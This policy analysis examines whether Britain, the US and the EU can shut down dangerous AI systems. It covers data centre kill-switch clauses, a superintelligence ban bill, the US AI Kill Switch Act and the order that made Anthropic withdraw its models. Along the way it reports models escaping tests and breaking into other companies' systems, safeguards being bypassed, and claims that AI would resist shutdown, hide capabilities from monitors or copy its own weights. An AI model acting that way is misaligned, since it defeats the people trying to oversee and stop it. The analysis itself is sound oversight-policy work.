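Three days before the statement, the government had responded to another of Sobel's proposals, a bill against superintelligent AI called the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. He was due to present it on Tuesday 8 September. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill because it was not the "right approach". The government was, however, exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

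In both responses, the government refused and then promised to look at something more targeted. Coxon's resignation became public between them and put AI at the top of the news, but it does not seem to have changed the government's position in those three days. Tuesday's refusal was clearly a policy choice, but on Friday the spokesperson talked about what Britain "cannot" do, which sounds more like a fact. The responses are otherwise similar, which suggests that Friday's refusal was a policy choice too.

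The argument about development elsewhere also applies more to Tuesday's bill than to the shutdown clause. A British ban on developing superintelligence would do little for Britain's safety if an American or Chinese company developed it the following year. Sobel had anticipated this, since according to Figueiredo he intended the bill as a first step towards international rules. The success of the shutdown clause in an emergency inside a British data centre did not depend on what other countries did.

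### Objections the spokesperson did not make

In the sentences LBC quotes, the spokesperson cited no legal barrier, such as human rights law, a treaty or the limits of British jurisdiction, and did not address Clement-Jones's complaint that ministers lacked a clear power to order a shutdown. The spokesperson could have replied that the Bill's national security directions would give ministers enough power.

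The spokesperson also did not mention the harm that a shutdown might do. They described essential services as things that "we all rely on" and said that the Bill would protect them, but did not say that turning off a data centre would cut people off from those services. Anyone who gives disruption as the government's reason for refusing the power is therefore adding an argument that the spokesperson did not make. The same applies to anyone who cites the risk of a false alarm or the worry that a shutdown order would come too late, because the spokesperson mentioned neither.

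The government gave the press only a few sentences, which are not a full account of its thinking, and officials may have discussed all of these objections in private. But only the argument about development and misuse elsewhere and Baroness Lloyd's two points in committee can fairly be attributed to the government in early September.

### How ministers' language changed in the autumn

In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, which the government published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan said that much of the technology that will shape the economy, public services and national security "is being developed outside this country", and that this was now a question of national security and of democratic power. He treated development abroad as a reason for Britain to seek more control, whereas the spokesperson had used it in September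 to explain why a British power would achieve little. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said, according to ITPro.

His announcement also promised to make Britain better prepared for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, which is closer to what Clement-Jones had asked for than anything in the September statement. But he relied on persuasion with the companies, telling them not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She was right on the evidence of that day, since ITPro reported that the government was still only looking at stronger protections and ways to report incidents.

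The amendment of 19 October went further. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world.

On 30 November Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee that nations must urgently agree on the core principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). An international agreement would address the September objection because it would cover the models being developed elsewhere. Each signatory would presumably still need a way to stop an AI system on its own territory.

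## Models developed and hosted abroad

In its September statement, the government gave one reason against a shutdown power, that people could go on developing or misusing a model "elsewhere". How much this matters depends on where the dangerous system is running and how it causes harm in Britain.

### Where companies build and run AI

Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from the whole of Europe. Some frontier work takes place in Britain at Google DeepMind, the American-owned company that develops Google's Gemini models and has its headquarters in London.

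Computing power is just as concentrated. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimated from a worldwide sample of large AI computers that the United States had about 75% of their total performance in March 2025, and China about 15%. Britain shared the remaining tenth with every other country, so its share was probably a few per cent at most. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which became Britain's most powerful supercomputer that summer, has 5,448 AI chips. Elon Musk's company xAI already had about 200,000 in Colossus, the computer it built in Memphis.

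Companies have built many more data centres since then, in Britain as well as abroad, so these figures are only a guide to the proportions. They also do not show where a British user's question is processed, because an American company may answer it from a data centre in London.

Britain is unlikely to catch up with the United States and China. In a University of Surrey white paper, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski call competing with them head-to-head all but impossible, given the money, infrastructure and people those countries have invested. Because another country could cut off Britain's access to foreign technology, Mark Boost of the British cloud company Civo told ITPro that ministers should buy British, and the Surrey paper recommends running frontier models locally. Running foreign models locally would also bring more of them within reach of a British shutdown order.

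### Four cases

An AI agent, such as the one that schedules repairs for water companies in the earlier example, consists of a model and an ordinary program. The program keeps track of the task, sends questions to the model and carries out the answers, for instance by changing a pump setting. The program and the model often run in different places. Stopping the program stops only that agent, while stopping the model affects every agent that depends on it, except those whose programs can switch to another model.

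#### A US model served from US data centres

Suppose a software company in Reading runs the repair agent's program on its own servers, and the model is in Virginia. A minister could, without much legal difficulty, order the company to turn the program off, since it is British and supplies essential services. The agent would then stop interfering with the pumps, but the model would still answer questions from everyone else.

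If the fault was in the model itself, other British companies' agents might be going wrong too. The minister would then want the American developer to withdraw the model from the whole country. It is unclear whether the clause would have covered a developer with no servers in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic both have London offices, so a British court could act against some people and money there, but those staff may have no control over the servers. In practice the minister would rely largely on the developer's wish to keep its British customers.

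If the developer agreed, British users would lose the model and everyone else would keep it, as the spokesperson described. That would still be enough to protect the water companies' pumps, because the model could affect them only through the agents that used it.

The government had raised a similar difficulty in March, over a proposal to make it illegal to supply chatbots that promote terrorism. Home Office minister Lord Hanson objected that the new offences would apply only to companies based in the UK, de Wolfe reported in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism*. Hanson said the government wanted to look seriously at how to deal with overseas companies. Peers backed the proposal anyway, by 203 votes to 148.

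#### A US model running in a British data centre

If the developer had put a copy of the model in a data centre in Slough, and the agent's program ran there too, the minister could choose among several recipients: the operator of the building, the cloud company that owns the servers, the developer, and the software company that sells the agent. Officials would know whom to contact, because the Bill makes data centres above its thresholds regulated essential services.

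Foreign ownership makes little difference in this case, because the chips, the power supply and the people who look after them are all in Britain. If the developer's head office in California told its staff to ignore the order, officials could still turn the servers off.

Everything on those servers would stop, including other customers' work if the minister shut down the whole building. Copies of the model in Dublin or Virginia would keep running. Cloud companies often design their systems to move work to another site when one fails, so the repair agent could be running again on servers in Dublin a few minutes later. To prevent that, the minister would also have to order the software company to withdraw the agent. The clause would have allowed both orders.

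During a training run, developers regularly save the partly trained weights so that they can resume after a fault. Cutting the power in Slough would end the run there, but a developer that had sent a saved copy abroad could continue on other chips, if it had enough of them. The "elsewhere" argument is therefore stronger for a training run than for the repair agent, although the developer would lose time and the use of the British chips.

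#### An open-weight model on a user's own machines

If a criminal gang downloaded an open-weight model, removed its safeguards and ran it on computers in a rented flat, there would be almost nobody Britain could usefully give an order to. The gang's members are not data centre operators, and a handful of users is hardly a "substantial scale". The developer could stop publishing the weights and download sites could remove the file, but the gang's copy would keep working, even without an internet connection.

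The government is right about this case. If the police found the flat, they could seize the computers, but they could do that without the clause.

A laptop can run a small open-weight model, but the largest ones need several of the expensive chips that data centres use. Many people who want to run them therefore rent servers. If those servers are in Britain, the operator can turn them off even though the weights are public.

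#### An attack by an AI agent running overseas

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments over the summer. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, and Anthropic's got into the systems of three organisations. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Anthropic's account suggests that its models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner and did not deliberately break out.

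If one of the victims had been a British hospital, the clause would have been little use to a minister. There could well have been an emergency as the clause defined it, because an AI system operating from a data centre would have compromised the hospital's systems. But the data centre would have been abroad, and an unreleased model is not in use on a substantial scale, so the minister would have had nothing suitable to shut down.

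Read literally, the clause would have let the minister shut down a British data centre that was under attack, because it did not require the data centre to be running the dangerous AI. A shutdown would have kept the agent away from the machines inside, but it would also have caused much of the same damage as the attack.

The agent would carry on until the company running it noticed or that company's government stepped in. In the meantime the hospital could disconnect its systems and change its passwords. If the agent had rented or hijacked servers in Britain, British authorities could order those turned off, but the agent could then look for others.

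### What blocking can and cannot do

The spokesperson spoke of "blocking access to models in the UK". The broadband and mobile companies that connect people to the internet usually do the blocking. When someone opens a chatbot, their device looks up the numerical address for the website's name, then connects to that address and exchanges encrypted data with it. A broadband company can refuse to answer the lookup, drop all traffic to the address, or watch for the website's name at the start of a connection and cut that connection off. British broadband companies already block pirate film and football sites when a court orders them to.

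A block like that would stop most casual users from reaching the model. It would probably also stop many British businesses whose software sends requests straight to the model's usual address. That could help if the model was damaging the systems that used it.

People could get round a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through an encrypted link to a server in another country. The broadband company sees only a connection to the VPN. Businesses could do so without meaning to. If a hospital's booking software runs in Ireland and sends requests to the model from there, a British broadband company sees a connection to the booking software and has no reason to stop it.

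Blocking by address can also block the wrong websites, because many sites share an address. In 2013 British broadband companies acting on a court order against a football streaming site also cut off the *Radio Times* website. The large models run on cloud services that host thousands of other customers, so the same mistake could do more harm now.

The developer can enforce a block better than the broadband companies can. It can close accounts with British billing details, even if the customer connects through a VPN, and it can cut off the Irish booking company by name. Blocking therefore works best when the foreign developer cooperates, and a minister who has that cooperation may not need the broadband companies.

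These measures do little to stop an attack from abroad. Blocking a chatbot's website stops people in Britain from sending requests to the model, but an agent attacking Britain can connect from any address it controls, including hijacked computers inside the country. Defenders can block each address as they find it, but they can't list them in advance.

### How far the argument goes

The four cases differ in how the danger reaches Britain. If a model does harm through British companies' use of it, cutting off that use protects people in Britain whatever happens abroad, so the "elsewhere" argument has little force. If someone is using the model to attack from outside, or is developing a more dangerous one, the danger doesn't depend on British access and the argument is correct.

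When the dangerous system is on servers in Slough, the argument is beside the point, whatever copies of the model are doing in Virginia.

Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* goes further than the government did, and overstates the case, by claiming that a kill switch can be effective only with international agreement on when and how to use it. The UK could shut down a data centre in Berkshire without agreement from Washington or Beijing. It would need an agreement to stop copies of the same model in other countries, but that is a different aim.

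The government did not apply its own standard to the rest of the Bill. When the minister opened the Commons debate in January, the first example was the ransomware attack on Synnovis, carried out by people who had logged on from thousands of miles away. The Bill makes British organisations harder to attack, and ministers consider that worth doing even though it will not stop criminals abroad from writing ransomware or using it on other countries' hospitals.

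The government's argument would be better if it were about how often the power would be useful. If AI emergencies were spread around the world in proportion to computing power, well under a tenth would begin on British servers. Data centre operators would install shutdown equipment and hold exercises for emergencies that usually began abroad. The proportion could be higher for emergencies affecting Britain, since some public bodies prefer to keep their data in the country, and systems that serve British hospitals and water companies are perhaps more likely than average to run there. Nobody has good enough data to say how much higher. This would be a reason to compare the cost of the power with the harm it might prevent, but the spokesperson did not do so.

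### What supporters and sceptics replied

ITPro quoted Clement-Jones calling the power a "vital safety net". A safety net is for cases that other protections have missed, and it can be worth having even if it covers only some of them. On that view, ministers' inability to stop an agent running in Virginia is no reason to leave them unable to stop one in Slough. This defence works for a power with modest aims. It is less convincing when supporters also present the power as protection against superintelligence, because the power would cover only British data centres and most of the places where someone might build a superintelligence are abroad.

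In the post that Computer Weekly quoted, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI made an argument from sovereignty that covered only threats on British soil. A country normally expects to be able to stop dangerous activity on its own territory, whoever owns the equipment, even if the same activity is possible in a neighbouring country.

Other countries also have an interest in Britain being able to shut down AI systems running there. If an agent running in Slough were attacking hospitals in Ohio, American officials could not turn it off themselves and would expect the British government to be able to. If every government declined to take such a power because models also run abroad, no government could act, wherever the emergency began.

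In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, written for LBC the week after Coxon's resignation, Miotti says that "superintelligence developed anywhere" threatens every country. He concludes that governments must prohibit it worldwide, beginning with agreements between pairs of countries. The government's spokesperson had used much the same premise as a reason not to take a domestic power.

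Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligent systems from American companies to overwhelm Britain with or without a shutdown power, and he favoured diplomacy with Washington. That preference follows from his prediction, since the American government, unlike the British, has authority over those companies.

How much Britain could achieve is uncertain. It can offer AISI's expertise in testing, and it has some influence as a large market and the home of Google DeepMind. But when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June, British users lost them without warning, which suggests that American officials may not have given British interests much weight.

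Britain could also negotiate with Washington while keeping the means to shut down its own data centres. Kokotajlo's argument is more persuasive as advice about priorities. If he is right about where the danger lies, ministers should spend most of their effort on American policy and should not feel safe just because they have a shutdown power.

### Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

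In July, before the government rejected his amendment, Alex Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the kill switch it proposed was necessary but did not deal with the deeper problem. He argued that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown and copy itself, so nobody would control it once it existed. If he is right, a switch would be of little use against superintelligence, and governments everywhere would have to stop companies from building it. Sobel therefore proposed a British ban and a legal duty on ministers to seek a global one.

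Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. According to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI drafted the Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The details below come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes the same definition, new offences and duty to seek a global ban in the Bill as introduced.

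#### The ban at home

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing such a system intentionally, or with reckless disregard for the risk, would be a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

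A definition like this is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can safely build a system to find out whether it could defeat the army. The draft therefore also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources**, which must include AI computing power. Ministers could require large suppliers to keep a register of who uses their chips and, as far as they know, for what.
- **Skills**, such as the ability to break into computer systems or manipulate people without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving them, including filtering the training data.
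- **Accelerants**, which must include automated AI research. This would be banned outright, and the ban could apply to a company that let agents design and run experiments without a person approving each main stage.

The draft would also let the Home Secretary issue emergency directions, which resemble the shutdown power but fix several of its weaknesses. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity or turn off equipment when one of these skills had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security, even if no systems had yet been compromised. The minister would have to consider whether a less restrictive measure would do. A direction would last six months at most unless renewed, and disobeying one would be an offence. The amendment to the cyber security Bill had none of these features.

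The drawback is much heavier control over ordinary AI development. Cyber security companies, for example, want models that are good at finding weaknesses in software, but the precautions would discourage developers from building them. The draft requires ministers to explain why the precautions go no further than is needed to address the risk, but ministers would still find it difficult to decide where that limit lies.

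#### The limits of the ban abroad

Under the draft, activities that took place wholly outside the UK would not be an offence. Activities would count as taking place in the UK if a substantial part of the technical, computing, operational or organisational work was done there. A laboratory that designed its models in London and trained them in Texas would probably be covered, and so would an American executive who directed the London team. If the company moved that team to Texas as well, the ban would no longer apply.

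The emergency direction has the same limit. The draft does not require the recipient to be in Britain, but a foreign company that ignored a direction about servers in Virginia would commit no offence if all its relevant activities were abroad. So the Bill by itself would do nothing about the first and last of the four cases above, except where part of the work happened in Britain.

The international part is meant to fill that gap. Ministers would have to seek a worldwide agreement that includes inspection, enforcement and measures to persuade countries outside it to join. They would hold or co-host a ministerial meeting in each half of the year, work with Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and report to Parliament annually on progress.

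The duty is only to seek an agreement, and the British ban would apply whether or not other countries agreed to one. Britain could give up some AI research while American and Chinese companies continued theirs. Supporters would answer that Britain cannot credibly ask others to stop work it allows at home. That argument has some merit, but the countries with most of the world's chips have the most to give up and would need a stronger reason than Britain's example. Sobel conceded in July that the Bill might not deliver an agreement on its own.

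ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. In the United States, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders' office also sets out both a domestic ban and a policy of seeking international agreements. Pinsent Masons thought that proposal unlikely to make much progress under the Trump administration and a Republican Congress.

#### Support in Parliament

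In a letter dated 11 September, the day of the government's statement on the shutdown power, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back Sobel's Bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to build a "coalition of the willing".

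The government had already refused to support the Bill, which the Commons had scheduled for a second reading on 13 November. Private members' bills seldom become law without government help. But the international agreement that the signatories wanted would have met the spokesperson's objection about AI development abroad. The four sentences that LBC quoted did not mention such an agreement.

The draft also requires ministers to prepare for the agreement to fail. Within six months of the Bill becoming law, they would need plans for keeping the government and critical infrastructure running if someone developed a superintelligent system, in the UK or abroad. The armed forces, the intelligence services and the police would all have roles in the plans, and ministers would have to arrange an exercise to test them every six months.

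## What the United States and the European Union can order

The US government can give American developers orders that Britain cannot, and in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) had described the Trump administration's dealings with developers as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework for vetting new models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would matter to Britain because AISI can test American models before release only if their developers share them.

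### The order to Anthropic

Mondaq's *License To Model* explains that Fable 5 was essentially Anthropic's more restricted Mythos model with safeguards added for public use. Within days of its release, researchers at Amazon reportedly got round those safeguards and made Fable do cyber security work it was supposed to refuse. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

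Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5.21pm Washington time (10.21pm in Britain) on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. About seven hours after the letter arrived, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had disabled both models.

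The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. American citizens could lawfully have kept using Fable. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers, including those in Britain. Users lost access wherever they lived because the government had acted on the company that ran the model.

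AISI was one of several bodies that together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before its launch. That work did not exempt Britain from the order, and under the letter's terms AISI's British staff were foreign nationals like any others.

Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers could switch to an older one if their software allowed it. The order did not require the company to delete any weights, and its American staff could still use both models. The order was enough to address the government's worry that people would misuse Fable, but it would not have been enough against a model that was trying to escape. The June case shows how fast a cooperative company can withdraw a product, but it is weaker evidence about stopping an AI agent that is already loose on other people's computers.

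### A doubtful legal basis

Export controls let a government require a licence before certain goods, software or technical information leave the country or reach foreigners. The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered every foreigner in the world. The department has fairly regularly used such letters more narrowly, to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

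The letter gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

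Neither ground fitted well. In published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that giving someone remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. People who use Fable receive its answers but not its weights. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. A regulation about Chinese and Russian intelligence services is also an odd basis for cutting off ordinary users in Britain. One Anthropic customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive cancelled, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

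Anthropic obeyed, although it argued that the reported technique had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Wilful breaches of the 2018 Act can bring up to 20 years in prison, so executives had a strong reason to comply first and argue later. The shutdown was quick because the government had power over the company's people and property, even though its legal case was weak.

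### How Fable came back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The government had approved a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable until Lutnick ended the requirement for both models in a third letter, dated 30 June, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it.

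The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards and agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American organisations, so ending the licence requirement did not give British organisations access.

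None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where American agencies normally publish their rules, so a British hospital or bank that depended on Fable could not look up what might lead the government to cut it off again. After what happened to Anthropic, other developers have good reason to treat a government request as an order. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, according to Mayer Brown, another American developer released its new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The administration reportedly finished its framework for such releases in early August. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

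At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned Donald Trump that if America could turn off "the switch" from one day to the next, this would damage American AI companies as well as the economies building on their products. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, which recounts the exchange, adds that the United States has no such switch for the leading Chinese models, because their weights are public. Washington could have Fable turned off because Anthropic had kept the model's weights private.

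### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The sponsors also wanted a proper legal basis for what the Commerce Department did in June, when it had to "awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). ControlAI, which worked on Sobel's clause, also supports the American bill.

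Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system. The order would go to the company that operates the system and offers it to others. Unlike an order under the British clause, it would not go to the data centre's owner. American officials have less need to involve data centres because they already have authority over the developers.

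The company would be covered only if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million and the company had earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The publisher of a free open-weight model would probably not meet the revenue requirement.

Before giving an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that at least one of these things had happened:

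- The AI system, or someone else, sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

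Only the second of these requires any harm. An American official could therefore act earlier than a British minister could have under Clement-Jones's clause, which required both a compromised network and a catastrophic risk. The wording about unintended goals is so broad that it might cover a sales chatbot that began refunding everyone who complained. But the American order would have to be proportionate, which the British clause did not require, so the secretary could hardly shut down a whole model over some refunds.

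These events would not count if they happened during "red-teaming", in which testers look for a system's flaws, or during other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that the models left that environment when they entered another company's servers. But that argument would not extend the bill to the unreleased model, because the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others.

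The bill fits the June case badly too. Researchers had shown they could get around Fable's safeguards, but Fable had not resisted a shutdown or killed anyone. To use it, officials would have had to argue that a model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend when a user bypasses its safeguards. Lieu's office still presents the bill as a response to both incidents.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, without giving the government access to its servers. It would have to keep the model's weights and records and tell users, as far as is practical, how the order affected them. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. British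 customers of an American model would probably receive a notice, but neither they nor the British government would have a right to be consulted.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that the law would work in a real emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use it immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also feared that companies would do only the minimum the law required. The bill's reporting deadline gives his first point some support, since companies would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 24 hours for a first report under the British Bill. On the other hand, Anthropic withdrew two models in an evening, though no law required it to prepare for a shutdown.

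A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary act before an incident. The secretary could suspend AI development at a company whose actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill comes closer to what Sobel wanted in Britain because it covers models still in development.

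On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, and MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reported that the Republican Brett Guthrie had also backed a kill-switch requirement. Democrats will control the next Congress, but according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), they are likely to struggle, partly because Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

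### What the European Commission can order

The European Union has few frontier developers, and the best known is Mistral AI in Paris. But the EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when a company's documents leave doubt about whether the company is complying, or to investigate a "systemic risk", which broadly means a large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Commission can ask for access to the model and to source code. Under Article 93, it can then request that the company meet its obligations, reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

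The Commission can fine a company that refuses its request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Under the American bill, the same developer could owe that much after defying an emergency order for 75 days.

These articles leave it to the developer to carry out a withdrawal, and give European officials no way to turn an AI system off themselves. A developer in California would withdraw a system by refusing European customers, and it would have a reason to comply because it wants to keep selling to the EU's roughly 450 million people.

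Italy used similar leverage on its own in 2023. At the end of March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, had no office in the EU at the time, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once. Some Italians used VPNs to get around the block. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after responding to the authority by giving users more information and more control over their data.

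Threatening to exclude a company from a market doesn't work if the company would rather lose that market than comply. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a forthcoming AI model in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A developer that stays out can still train and sell its models everywhere else. A Chinese company that releases its model weights for free may have few European sales to lose.

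Unreleased models are another gap. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the company is testing it in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers an agent that gets out of a test by accident. The Commission's authority is therefore strongest over products on the market, although a more capable unreleased model might be more dangerous.

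The EU's powers also suit slower problems. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with a company before requesting a measure, and it must hear the company's side before imposing a fine. This process is reasonable when a developer has neglected its safety testing, but it would be little help to a water company whose pump settings were already changing.

### What Britain could do

The US government got Anthropic to turn off a frontier model in one evening by sending it a letter. A British minister who sent the same letter would have had much less power to enforce it. Britain's export controls apply to what leaves Britain, not to model weights that an American company holds in the United States. The company could also close its London office and keep the model running.

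Google DeepMind is the closest Britain has to its own frontier AI developer. Parliament could pass a law allowing ministers to stop work in its London laboratories, which would matter if the danger came from the research. But DeepMind's parent company could still run finished Gemini models on servers in America.

Britain would find it easier to copy the EU than the United States, because the EU's method does not require a developer to be based in the country. Britain has about 69 million people, less than a sixth of the EU's population, so a company would lose less by leaving, but few companies would want to tell investors that they had lost the British market over safety. The amendment that the government tabled in October, to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, depends on companies' reluctance to lose that market.

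The threat of withdrawing a model from British customers can achieve more than withdrawal itself, which would leave the model running elsewhere. If companies had to let AISI test a model before selling it in Britain, one that left the institute out, as Anthropic did on 1 September, would lose British sales. If AISI found a fault, a company would probably correct it in the model it sold to everyone, since keeping a separate, less safe version for other countries would be expensive and hard to defend.

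## What a shutdown would interrupt

Turning off a data centre to stop a dangerous AI system would also cut off people who have nothing to do with that system. Commentators and industry writers raised this objection before and after the September statement, but the government's spokesperson did not raise it in the sentences LBC quotes.

The harm would depend on what the minister ordered. Closing a data centre would stop all the computing inside it, whereas withdrawing one AI model would stop only the products built on it. The damage would also depend on how much the country relies on that data centre or those products. The country clearly relies on data centres, but its reliance on AI is much harder to measure.

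### One building, many customers

*Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes four types of site. Some organisations run a data centre only for their own use. "Co-location" companies rent space to many customers, cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run very large "hyperscale" sites, and some newer sites specialise in AI.

In a co-location building, a bank's payment records may sit in a locked cage a few metres from a start-up's AI chips. Both customers rely on the same power supply, generators, cooling and engineers. Cloud customers share even more, because one physical server often runs several customers' programs at once, separated only by software.

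AI products also need a lot of ordinary computing. The repair agent in the earlier example, which runs in Slough, needs a model, a database of jobs, a login service and a program that sends instructions to engineers. An official in the building could not pick out "the AI" and unplug it.

A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article for financial technology firms on Sobel's version of the power, lists what might share infrastructure with a dangerous system in the City: trading systems, trade settlement, risk calculations and market data. Closing the building that houses this infrastructure could interrupt all of them. The article does say that a shutdown could work against an AI system concentrated in one British site.

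The objection is weakest for a site that only trains AI models. Closing it would delay the developer's work and cost it money, but no hospital or bank would lose a service it already uses. Such sites may become more common. The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, which can support data centres of more than 500 megawatts (MW), and Britain's total capacity is only about 2,000 MW. If more AI work moves to specialised buildings, ministers could close one with less harm to everyone else, unless hospitals and banks depend on the models running there.

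#### Critical infrastructure

In September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside sectors such as energy and water. This gave the industry a dedicated team of officials and priority help from the security agencies, but it did not impose legal duties on operators. The Bill would impose such duties on operators of data centres above a certain size.

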